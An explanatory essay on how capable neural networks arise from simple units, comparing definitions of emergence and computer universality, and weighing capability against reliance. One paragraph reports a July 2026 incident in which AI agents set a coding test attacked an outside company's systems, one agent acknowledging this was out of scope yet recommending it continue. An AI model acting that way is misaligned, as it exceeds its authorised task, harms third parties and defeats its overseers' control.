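# Complex abilities from simple parts at scale, in neural networks and in biology, and whether we must understand a system before trusting it

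## The argument from scale and the argument for caution

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a great many small, nearly identical calculations. Each calculation is a few multiplications, an addition and one fixed rule, simple enough to do on paper. Yet large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots and coding agents, can translate, write working software and answer exam questions.

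People draw two lessons from the contrast. The argument from scale is that simple parts can make a capable whole, as they do in computers and brains, whose parts do little alone. The argument for caution is that people should be careful how far they rely on a trained network, because nobody designed or fully understands how its calculations fit together. Debaters often set the two arguments against each other, though how capable a network can be and how far to rely on it are separate questions.

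### From one unit to a network

The small part is a unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. With two inputs the sum is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and the simplest fixed function is a threshold: output 1 if z is above 0, otherwise output 0. The textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2024), *Speech and Language Processing*, has an example with both weights at 1 and the bias at −1. Inputs of 1 and 1 give a sum of 1, so the output is 1. Inputs of 1 and 0 give a sum of 0, so the output is 0. This unit computes the logical function AND: it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Raise the bias to 0 and the same unit computes OR.

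No choice of weights and bias will make a threshold unit compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Inputs of 0 and 0 must give 0, so b cannot be positive. Inputs of 1 and 0, and of 0 and 1, must each give 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, and so is their total, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Because b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as that total, so it is positive too. The unit therefore outputs 1 for inputs of 1 and 1, where XOR requires 0. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof of this limit in 1969, and the field then declined until the 1980s.

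Three units are enough to overcome it. Two of them form a layer that receives the inputs, and the third receives their outputs. This time, the fixed function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The first unit computes x₁ + x₂, the second computes x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the third subtracts twice the second result from the first.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Output |
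|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first layer has recoded the inputs so that the last unit receives the same values for both cases that call for a 1, and can separate them from the rest. A university course text, *Breaking Through*, gives a much more general result: with enough units, a network with one layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The result guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that anyone can find them.

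The fixed function is essential because without it each layer would only multiply and add. Any stack of such layers reduces algebraically to a single layer, so even a billion units could not compute XOR.

### Training and scale

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The XOR network has nine, few enough to choose by hand. Larger networks get theirs from training, which starts with random values and corrects them in small steps.

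If the AND unit's threshold is replaced with a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, inputs of 1 and 0 give a sum of 0 and an output of 0.5, when the correct output is 0. The correction rule, gradient descent, moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, it lowers the first weight from 1 to 0.95 and the bias from −1 to −1.05. The second weight doesn't change, because its input was 0 and so it didn't contribute to the error. The output falls to about 0.475, which is still wrong but closer to 0. In a network with many layers, backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect that error. The whole process repeats billions of times.

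A language model is trained to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word). The newer draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates this with the words "so long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words less. If the training text continues with "all", the error is the negative natural logarithm of 0.44, or about 0.82. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. To write text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

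Predicting the next word well requires many kinds of knowledge. The word after "the square root of 4 is" depends on arithmetic, and the next word in other sentences depends on who wrote a particular book. Developers then train the same parameters further on instructions paired with good responses, on people's preferences between answers, and on problems whose answers a program can check.

Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation combined. Jurafsky and Martin say current models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters and are trained on trillions to tens of trillions of tokens of text. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) describes a system that the French company Mistral trained for about two months on 4,000 specialised chips. It uses 49 billion of its trillion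 parameters, roughly one in twenty, to process any given token.

### The argument from scale

The argument runs as follows.

1. Each part of a neural network is simple: a unit multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function.
2. Enough simple parts, suitably connected and with suitable parameters, can do complex things that none of them can do alone.
3. So the simplicity of the parts is no evidence against the capability of the whole. "It is only arithmetic" does not show that a network lacks a capability.

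Nobody disputes the first premise. The XOR network proves the second on a very small scale, and the idea is old. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that machines built from such units can behave "in a very complicated manner when the number of units is large". Complicated behaviour is not necessarily capable behaviour, though. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) points out that a language model's first predictions, made with random parameters, are essentially no better than chance, yet the untrained network has as many units as the trained one. Having many units makes complex behaviour possible, but the network needs training to do anything useful, so the second premise depends heavily on the word "suitable".

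The argument targets a mistake that Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. A critic describes a system in simpler terms, such as statistics, linear algebra or next-word prediction, and concludes that it cannot have some mental capacity. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. Millière and Buckner accept that the conclusion would follow if the critic also showed that systems of the simpler kind are incapable of the capacity. Minsky and Papert showed that a single unit cannot compute XOR, but their argument does not apply once a second layer is added. Anyone who claims that arithmetic in general cannot amount to reasoning, for example, needs to show it in a comparable way.

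The label "just a next-token predictor" is no better. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, 2024) accepts that engineers build and train the models to predict the next token, but argues that the label understates what they are. The label applies equally to a model's best and worst answers, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

The conclusion in step 3 removes an objection, but it doesn't establish that any particular network can do any particular thing. Nor does it support the stronger claim, which enthusiasts sometimes make, that more scale will produce any capability. That claim requires a given training method, on given data, to find the right arrangement of parts, while the second premise is only about what some arrangement can do. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) traced certain failures to the training method, not the network's architecture.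 This result is two years old and doesn't show what current models can do, because developers now add other kinds of training. But it illustrates how an architecture may permit a capability that a particular kind of training fails to find. Whether more scale closes such gaps has to be tested by experiment.

The basic error in "only arithmetic" is the fallacy of composition, which is to assume that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. The fallacy of division is to assume that what is true of the whole must be true of the parts. The *Fallacies* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a research team as an example. Excellent researchers may make a poor team if they cannot work together, and an excellent team may include people who do no research. According to *The Fallacy of Composition* (*Journal of Applied Logic*, 2015), people often carelessly conflate the two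 fallacies.

It is a fallacy of composition to argue that a network cannot reason because none of its units can, and a fallacy of division to argue that some unit must know French because the network translates it. Some inferences from part to whole are valid. If every unit does only arithmetic, then the network does only arithmetic, and the critic is right about that. But a single unit's inability to compute XOR does not carry over to the network.

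A network can be hard to understand even when each of its units is easy to understand, so reasoning from the parts to the whole can also mislead optimists.

### The argument for caution

This second argument starts from where the parameters came from.

1. Training, not a designer, found the mechanism by which a network produces its behaviour: which parts do what, and how they work together.
2. People understand that mechanism only incompletely.
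3. What the network does in conditions nobody has tested depends on that mechanism.
4. So people should limit their reliance on it, above all where untested conditions are likely and mistakes are costly.

The people who build these systems agree on the first premise. Programmers write the structure of the network and the training procedure. As the Georgetown University research centre CSET explains, every ability comes from training, and nobody enters facts or rules of grammar by hand. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, borrows his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that the systems are "grown more than they are built".

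Amodei's 2025 essay also openly accepts the second premise. When a model summarises a financial document, he wrote, its makers have no precise idea why it chooses one word over another. Researchers have since learned more, but *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported in September that every leading laboratory still keeps a team to work out what its own AI is doing. Secrecy is not the main obstacle to understanding these models. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has published the model's parameters. Anyone with enough storage can inspect them all, but the model remains opaque, meaning that inspecting its parameters does not reveal how they produce an answer.

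The AND and OR units from earlier show why the third premise matters. Suppose a tester who wants an AND unit tries only two inputs, 0 and 0, then 1 and 1. Both units output 0 and then 1, so the tester would accept either. But on inputs of 1 and 0, AND outputs 0 and OR outputs 1. Repeating the first two tests would never reveal this difference, but looking at the bias would.

Large networks raise the same problem, though it is less clear-cut. A model that answers a test question correctly may have memorised the answer or may have a general method for finding it, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Millière and Buckner compare memorisation to a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses perfectly by looking up stored replies. They argue that language models do more than this, but that behaviour alone cannot show that a model's performance reflects competence.

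Still, the third premise is easy to overstate. If tomorrow's inputs closely resemble yesterday's, a good record is informative even if no one has looked inside the system. This is why the conclusion supports limits rather than refusal. Amodei gave examples of such limits in 2025: companies kept these models out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings, where a few mistakes could do great harm, and the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as those on mortgages. Some people go further and hold that we must understand a system's mechanism before we trust its capability at all. This is the priority claim, and it needs more support than the four steps above provide.

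### Capability and reliance

The two arguments are compatible. The argument from scale is about capability, or what a system can do under at least some conditions. The argument for caution is about what people should rely on the system to do, which depends largely on how consistently it does the right thing in the conditions where it is used. A single success can demonstrate a capability without showing how often, or where, the system fails.

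An incident in July 2026 shows that AI agents can be highly capable and still untrustworthy. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's agents, which had a coding test to solve, instead attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then recommended continuing. Such an attack takes considerable skill, and it is also a very clear reason not to leave those agents unsupervised. The incident therefore supports both the claim that the models are capable and the call for restraint.

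Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: whether a system works, how it works, and whether to rely on it. Tests bear most directly on whether it works. CSET notes that they can generally show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Asking a model to "think step by step", for example, has revealed mathematical ability that earlier tests missed. Finding out how a system works requires studying its mechanism, which a high test score does not reveal. Whether to rely on it depends on both answers and on factors outside the network, such as how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone would catch it in time.

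For the three-unit XOR network, we hardly need to separate the question of whether it works from the question of how. It has four possible inputs and nine parameters, so anyone can check every case and follow every step in a few minutes. A model with a trillion parameters has far too many possible inputs to check. People can have excellent evidence that it works and very little idea how, and they must still decide what to use it for.

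## What emergence means

The step from simple parts to a capable whole is usually called "emergence". In the loosest sense, a property is emergent when a whole has it and none of its parts does. The XOR network has such a property, but so do filing cabinets and decks of cards, as the philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002). We learn very little about language models from a sense this broad, so people who use the word seriously usually mean something stricter.

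People mean very different things by "emergence." The philosopher John Heil observes in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science* that philosophers who disagree about causation can still point to the same examples of it, but rival accounts of emergence seem to describe different phenomena. The accounts are easier to compare when applied to the same four cases: the temperature of a gas, a "glider" (a small moving pattern in a computer simulation), the food trails of an ant colony, and a language model that translates French into English.

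### New laws at larger sizes

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys a few fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knows those laws can reconstruct the rest of the world from them. He argued that describing larger assemblies of matter requires new concepts and laws, and that finding these takes as much invention as finding the fundamental ones did.

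Anderson's simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of physics do not favour this pyramid over its mirror image, and the molecule flips between the two about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had measured it flipping when he wrote. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, does not flip. The same laws apply to sugar, but they don't determine whether a particular molecule is left-handed or right-handed, so a chemist describing it must specify which. Anderson calls this broken symmetry. Such effects can be very hard to foresee. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone explained it.

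Temperature is a mild case of emergence in Anderson's sense. No single molecule has a temperature, so the concept is new, but physicists can derive it in a few lines from the motion of the molecules. A model that translates is a less clear case, because a new level in Anderson's sense has its own laws, and many correct translations don't amount to a law.

AI researchers often cite Anderson, though he doubted that his idea applied widely. He thought there might be "no useful parallel" between how complexity arises in simple physical systems and how it arises in biology and culture. He did expect that, in general, building up a whole from its parts would be nearly impossible, but that people could still learn a lot by taking it apart.

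### Derivable only by simulation

Gliders come from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and any other live cell dies.

In a row of three live cells, the middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The cells just above and below the middle have three each, so they come alive. The row becomes a column, and at the next step it becomes a row again, so after two steps we know what it will look like a million steps later. A glider is almost as easy to predict. It has five live cells, and every four steps it returns to its original shape one cell further along the diagonal, so in 4,000 steps on an empty grid it travels 1,000 cells.

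Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, seems to allow no such shortcut. It spreads, throws off gliders, and settles down only after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find that out is to run it. The philosopher Mark Bedau built a definition on cases like this in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A large-scale property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's rules and starting conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

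By this definition, whether a random pattern will soon produce a glider is usually emergent, but the path of a lone glider is not. The temperature of a sealed, insulated container of ideal gas is not emergent either. Because collisions only transfer energy between molecules, we can calculate the later temperature from the total energy at the start, without tracking any molecules.

Chalmers, confusingly, uses "weakly emergent" for whatever is unexpected given the low-level rules. He applies the term to gliders without qualification, since a person who has just read Conway's rules would hardly expect them. But surprise varies between observers and fades with familiarity. Bedau's definition depends on whether a shortcut exists, which is a mathematical fact, and he stresses that even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to simulate. Weak emergence in his sense is hard to establish.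 Bedau admits that he has no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut, only the evidence that nobody has found one.

A language model fits Bedau's definition quite well. Anyone with the parameters and a French sentence can derive the translation by running the network, and nobody knows a shorter method that works in general. The derivation is complete but explains almost nothing. Bedau warned that derivations by simulation can be too detailed for anyone to survey, and can hide simpler explanations at a larger scale. He also showed that, even without a shortcut, people can run many random patterns, measure how often gliders appear, and state the result as a reliable statistical law. Testers learn a model's error rate in much the same way.

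The definition is still too broad. Bedau accepts that it counts countless arbitrary patterns in the Game of Life as emergent, because there is no known shortcut for predicting them. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Nora Berenstain adds a second requirement, that the large-scale behaviour also be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full listing can capture it.

### Strong emergence

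Chalmers reserves "strong emergence" for phenomena that nobody could deduce from the low-level facts, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, physics needs extra fundamental laws to connect brain states with experiences.

Many philosophers reject strong emergence. Bedau called an earlier version of it, in which the whole acts directly on its parts, "uncomfortably like magic". He added that its defenders kept citing the same two scientists' papers, by then about 25 years old, and that this was not a sign of an active research field.

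The dispute matters less here than it may seem, because none of the four cases is strongly emergent. The network's arithmetic and any random draws determine every word of a translation. One can therefore argue that simple units can make a capable translator without proposing new laws of nature or taking a position on consciousness.

### Undesigned and abrupt abilities

Chalmers also describes emergence as the appearance of interesting properties outside the designer's goals. His example is a shared computer that starts to overload at about 35 users, although that number appears nowhere in its design. Much writing about language models uses the word similarly, for abilities that nobody trained the model to have.

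Whether an ability is emergent in this sense depends on the developers' aims. If they train a network on pairs of French and English sentences, translation is their goal, so it is not emergent. If they train it only to predict the next word and then discover that it translates, the ability is emergent. Once they start to train and test for translation, it no longer is, though the network may do the same calculations as before. Ants have no designer, but Chalmers says we may treat evolution as one. Whether a colony's trails are a goal or a by-product then depends on whether we take evolution to be "designing" genes or whole organisms.

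AI researchers most often use the word in yet another sense. In 2022, as *Emergence* (2025) recounts, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and they cited Anderson in support. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists translation from a few examples among such abilities, and adds that some of the apparent suddenness may come from how researchers score the tests. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) objects that a concept is unreliable if whether something counts as an instance depends on how it is measured. It also notes that this usage makes no claim about mechanism. A sudden jump would still be worth knowing about, particularly for people who must plan for the next model, but it is a pattern in test scores, whereas Anderson was writing about the laws that a larger system obeys.

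| Sense | Temperature of a gas | Glider | Ant trails | Translation by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New laws at a larger size | Yes, but easy to derive | Yes, simple ones | Plausibly | Open |
| Derivable only by simulation | No | Its path, no; its birth from a random pattern, usually | Probably | Probably |
| Not derivable even in principle | No | No | No | No |
| Outside the designer's goals | No designer | Yes | Depends on the view of evolution | Depends on the developers' aims |
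| Abrupt with scale | No | No | Only if trails fail below some colony size | On some tests |

Only one row has the same answer in every column, and that answer is no. So two people can agree on every fact about a language model and still disagree about whether its abilities are emergent.

### Descriptions that leave out the details

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that most claims about emergence in language models miss what made the idea useful in science. They say emergence requires a coarse-grained description, which is a shorter account of the system that leaves out small details and still predicts what it will do. In their view, whether a behavior is surprising or appears suddenly is irrelevant.

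A litre of air contains roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A full description needs six numbers for each molecule, three for its position and three for its momentum. For most purposes, an engineer needs only the pressure, volume and temperature. If the absolute temperature doubles in a rigid container, the pressure doubles, and we can predict this without tracking any molecules. Krakauer and colleagues say that the coarse variables "screen off" the details, meaning that once we know these variables, the details don't matter to the prediction. Similarly, people can build bridges without using quantum mechanics.

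A coarse description can be more informative than a detailed one. Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it jumps at random to one of those three, and from state 4 it stays at 4. Knowing that it is in state 2 still leaves three possibilities for the next step. If we merge the first three states into one, A, the next state is certain, because A always leads to A and 4 always leads to 4. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi measure this with "effective information", the number of bits that the present state gives about the next one when all present states are equally likely. The detailed description scores about 0.81 bits and the coarse one scores 1.

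Not every coarse description is useful, though. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that merging all the states into one passes the usual tests of consistency. The resulting description never makes a wrong prediction, but it scores 0 bits. So the requirement needs another condition, which Krakauer and colleagues leave mostly implicit, that the description must predict something we want to know.

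They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold.

1. Scaling: as the number of similar components grows, a new organisation appears that has a simpler description, as when many molecules make a fluid.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly at some point, as water does when it freezes, and the new state has its own description.
3. Compression: the system itself forms a compressed representation and uses it to work better.
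4. Novel bases: the system finds a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can compose a great many cases.
5. Generalisation: what the system acquires for one task also serves for others. The brain's maps of physical space, for example, also help to process information that has nothing to do with space.

Their best-known example of compression in a language-model-like network is OthelloGPT. Researchers trained it only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, then found a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues hesitated over this example because another study described the same representation as a large "bag of heuristics", which is not very compressed. They also thought there was only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose moves.

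For translation, the equivalent discovery would be something like an internal variable that represents a sentence's meaning, whichever language it is in. A researcher could use it to predict the translation without examining the individual weights. Good translations alone do not show that such a variable exists.

### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

In a fluid or a crystal, complex behaviour comes from simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules. Krakauer and colleagues call such systems "knowledge-out". Brains, economies and trained networks are "knowledge-in" systems. Their complexity comes largely from a complex environment, whose structure evolution or learning has built into their parts. Ant colonies are also knowledge-in, because ants evolved the habit of leaving chemical trails for other ants to follow.

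Explaining language models by analogy with physics faces a serious difficulty. Shuffling the molecules of a gas leaves its temperature unchanged, but shuffling the parameters of a trained network destroys its ability to translate. The gas needs only a large number of molecules to have a temperature, whereas the network needs many parameters with particular values, which training derived from an enormous amount of text. That text already contains translations, grammar lessons and bilingual conversations. Krakauer and colleagues argue that the more of an ability there is in the data, the weaker the case for calling it emergent. In the extreme case, every detail of the data would have a matching detail in the network, and there would be no coarse description anywhere.

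They conclude only that outward behaviour is not enough to establish emergence in knowledge-in systems, not that such systems can't show it. To establish it, someone has to find the coarse variables inside the system and show how the small parts produce them.

In a 1990 passage, Chalmers treated neural networks as a model case of emergence because they combine simple mechanisms in simple ways. He excluded conventional programs because the programmer puts the complexity in by hand. Training a neural network does follow a simple rule, but the trillion individually adjusted numbers it produces are not a simple arrangement. By that standard, a trained network looks more like a conventional program, except that no person wrote it.

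In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Vladimír Havlík (2025) argues that these abilities are emergent in the same way as phenomena in physics and biology. Part of his evidence is that networks are very sensitive to small changes. In one experiment, changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as choosing all the starting weights afresh. This sensitivity is a good reason to think that nobody can predict how a training run will go, which is close to what Bedau requires for emergence. But it is not evidence of a coarse-grained description, so it doesn't answer the challenge from Krakauer and colleagues.

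### Capability, intelligence and the proofs of 2026

Krakauer and colleagues also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator is very capable but not considered intelligent, because it cannot adapt its rule for square roots to a new kind of problem. They define emergent intelligence as the internal use of coarse-grained concepts to solve a broad range of problems, with small changes from one problem to the next. They describe this as doing "more with less", in contrast to accumulating special-purpose skills, which is doing "more with more". Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists applied to gravity, electric charge and sound.

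They conclude that language models show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence is so far unproven in them. They do not demonstrate that the models lack it.

Daniel Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most people would fail the same test. In a well-known experiment, participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at it from different directions. Some participants had first read, as part of a memory task, about a general who split up his army and attacked a fortress along several roads, but only 3 of these 15 found the solution. In another trial, experimenters told participants to use the story, and all of them did. Expertise is also narrow. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed randomly. Kilov concludes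 that human intelligence is largely "more with more", and that a large enough collection of specialised skills could also deserve to be called intelligence.

Kilov is persuasive about the name, but the distinction still holds, and it matters when deciding whether to rely on a system. If a system works from one general idea, its success on some problems is a reason to expect success on similar ones, but that reason is much weaker if the system has a collection of separate skills. This is also why patients prefer a surgeon who has done their particular operation before.

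In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that had long been open, some in a form that a computer can check line by line. Krakauer and colleagues, writing before this, had contrasted the gifted mathematician with "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". The proofs show that AI systems can solve those problems. They also answer one of the paper's doubts, that models may succeed by recalling examples from their training data. The models could not have memorised these proofs because the proofs did not yet exist, though the individual steps may have been familiar.

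It is much less clear what the proofs reveal about abstraction inside the network. A proof checker applies the same test whether a proof came from one compact idea or an enormous search. Krakauer and colleagues remark that every elegant algorithm has a brute-force alternative, and expected language models to be extraordinarily useful on problems that call for brute force.

The content of a proof is better evidence of abstract thought than its correctness. A proof that introduces a new concept to turn many separate cases into one at least contains real compression. It would also help to know how many attempts failed, how much computation the success took, and whether the same model could adapt the idea to a related problem with little further work. Kilov suggests tests along these lines. None of them can settle what happens inside the network, but we credit human mathematicians with abstract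 thought on similar evidence, without examining their neurons, so it would be odd to give this evidence no weight.

### Whether "it emerges from scale" explains anything

In the essay *The Futility of Emergence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complains that people use "emergence" as an explanation when it isn't one. He accepts "X emerges from Y" if a specific model of Y follows. Otherwise, he suggests deleting the word "emergent" from the sentence and checking whether any prediction changes. Heil makes the related charge that people who talk about emergence mistake gaps in our explanations for gaps in reality.

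"Temperature emerges from the motion of molecules" passes the test because a worked-out theory supports it. The theory equates temperature, up to a constant, with the average energy of the molecules' motion, and predicts how hard they will press on the walls of a container. "XOR emerges from three units" also passes because anyone can follow the arithmetic.

"Translation emerges from scale" explains little, but it isn't empty. It rules out a hand-written dictionary and counters the view that simple units could never translate. If it means that larger models translate better, experiments can test it, and the results would be useful to people who build models. But those results would show only that increasing scale helps, not what the network does with a French sentence. An explanation would have to describe which parts of the trained network carry what information about the sentence, and how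 they turn it into English. It would also let someone predict which sentences the model will get wrong, which the claim about scale does not.

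## The comparison with computers

Computers are the best evidence for the argument from scale, because we can follow every step from a part that does almost nothing to a machine that does arithmetic.

### From one gate to an adder

The simple part in a computer is a logic gate, a small circuit that takes inputs of 0 or 1 (in practice, low or high voltages) and outputs 0 or 1. A NAND gate, short for "not and", outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1.

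| a | b | a NAND b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four NAND gates can compute XOR, which a single threshold unit cannot. Gate 1 receives the inputs a and b. Gate 2 receives a and the output of gate 1, and gate 3 receives b and the output of gate 1. Gate 4 receives the outputs of gates 2 and 3.

| a | b | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Gate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
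| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding two binary digits takes only one more gate than XOR. In binary, 1 + 1 is 10, so the addition produces a sum digit and a carry. The sum digit is a XOR b, and the carry is a AND b. Gate 1 already computes the opposite of AND, so a fifth NAND gate, with gate 1's output on both its inputs, reverses it to give the carry.

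In longer numbers, each column may also receive a carry from the column to its right, so it has three digits to add. Nisan and Schocken, in *Boolean Arithmetic*, build this "full adder" from two of the two-digit adders and one extra gate. The first adder adds the column's own two digits, the second adds the incoming carry to the result, and the extra gate passes on a carry if either adder produced one. An efficient version uses nine NAND gates.

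A row of full adders, each passing its carry to the next, adds numbers of any length. When the row adds 6 (0110) and 7 (0111), the rightmost adder receives 0 and 1 and outputs 1. The next receives 1 and 1, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The third receives 1, 1 and the carry, so it outputs 1 and carries 1. The last receives 0, 0 and the carry, so it outputs 1. The result is 1101, which is 13.

Computers commonly work with 64-digit binary numbers, and this design needs 576 gates to add two of them. At four transistors per gate, that is 2,304 transistors, about as many as Intel's entire 4004 processor had in 1971. NVIDIA says that Rubin, a chip for AI work it introduced in January 2026, has 336 billion transistors. That is enough for nearly 146 million of these adders, though chip designers actually mix several kinds of gate and use faster adders that don't wait for the carry to pass through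 every column.

### Universality

NAND gates can build any logical function with a fixed number of inputs, not just addition. Nisan and Schocken (2005) give a recipe in *Boolean Logic*. It starts with a table listing the desired output for every combination of inputs. Each combination that should give 1 gets its own circuit, made from AND and NOT, which outputs 1 for that combination alone. OR then joins these circuits. The carry of a full adder, for example, is 1 for four of the eight combinations (011, 101, 110 and 111), so it needs four such circuits. NAND gates are enough for the whole recipe because they can make NOT, AND and OR.

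The recipe always works, but it can use far more gates than necessary. Two 64-digit binary numbers have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of digits, so the list for adding them would have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ rows. The chain of adders does the same job with 576 gates because addition has the same structure in every column. Most functions have no such structure. Claude Shannon showed in 1949, by counting the possible circuits, that nearly all functions of many inputs need enormous circuits. With 100 inputs, nearly all need more than 10²⁷ gates. So even in computing, large numbers of parts are useful mainly for tasks whose structure allows a circuit of manageable size.

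A fixed circuit accepts only a fixed number of inputs, whereas a computer program may need any amount of memory. A system is computationally universal if, given a suitable starting pattern and unlimited space and time, it can carry out any computation a computer can. Very simple rules can be universal. Rule 110 operates on a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that this rule is universal. The Game of Life is universal too. Its gliders can act as signals, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0, and collisions between them can act as logic gates.

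These results prove that simple parts can be combined to perform complex computations. They apply to neural networks because a threshold unit with two inputs, both weighted −1, and a bias of 1.5 is a NAND gate. The simplicity of a network's units is therefore not enough to show that the network cannot do something, since computers are also built from simple parts.

They do not prove that a given large assembly of simple parts does anything useful. A random pattern in the Game of Life usually settles into scattered blocks and blinking rows, and 336 billion transistors wired at random would mostly produce heat rather than useful results. In a universal system, the starting pattern has to contain the program, and someone or something has to supply it.

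Universality also limits what we can predict. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. Since the Game of Life can run any program, no method can determine, for every pattern, whether it will die out. We can therefore know every rule of a system and still have no general way to predict its future. The difficulty comes from how the parts are arranged, since an adder has equally simple parts and is completely predictable.

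### The universal approximation theorem

Neural networks have their own version of universality. One layer of units between input and output is enough to approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Mathematicians proved several forms of this universal approximation theorem around 1989.

We can build such a network by hand for a function of one input, such as x² for x between 0 and 1. We divide the range into 100 equal intervals and approximate the curve with a staircase that has one flat step per interval. Each of 99 threshold units switches on at the start of a new step, and the output unit adds up the heights of the steps so far. If each step sits halfway between the lowest and highest values of the curve in its interval, the error is always below 0.01. With 999 units and 1,000 intervals, it is below 0.001.

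The theorem is much weaker than it sounds. Polynomials have the same property, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, but this doesn't show that polynomials can write software. The number of units required may also be impractically large. If we divide each input's range into ten intervals, ten inputs give ten billion boxes to cover, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels gives 10⁷⁸⁴. Networks that handle images well must therefore use structure in the images, just as the adder uses the structure of addition.

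The largest gap is still that the theorem gives no method for finding the parameters. We could set the staircase's parameters because we already knew the function, but in training we have only examples. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that even for a network of three threshold units, deciding whether any parameters fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so it belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Training often works very well in practice, but the evidence for that comes from experiments.

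The theorem also does not cover inputs outside the chosen range. Tests using only numbers between 0 and 1 would find almost no error in the staircase network, but at x = 2 it outputs about 0.99, the height of its last step, when the correct answer is 4.

### Design in layers

The comparison with computers is weakest on how the parts came to be arranged. Engineers build a computer in layers. Transistors form gates, gates form adders, and adders and other circuits form a processor, which runs programs. Each layer has an interface that specifies what it must do for the layer above, and people working on the layer above need to know only that interface. Nisan and Schocken tell a designer to treat a gate as a black box, saying "we don't care how" it performs its operation.

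This ignorance is safe because somebody else has checked the gate. A full adder has eight possible combinations of inputs, so a tester can try them all. The 64-digit adder has 2¹²⁸, which would take about 10²² years to test at a billion a second. But if every full adder is correct and every carry goes to the next column, the whole chain is correct for the same reason that column addition on paper is. This is how we know it will work for pairs of numbers nobody has ever added.

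Nisan and Schocken designed the processor circuit that does arithmetic in their teaching computer by listing the operations they wanted, then working backwards to a few simple steps that could produce them all. To subtract 1 from x, for instance, the circuit sets its other input to all zeros, flips every digit to get the binary code for −1, and adds this to x. They describe the circuit's ability to do this as "the result of careful design".

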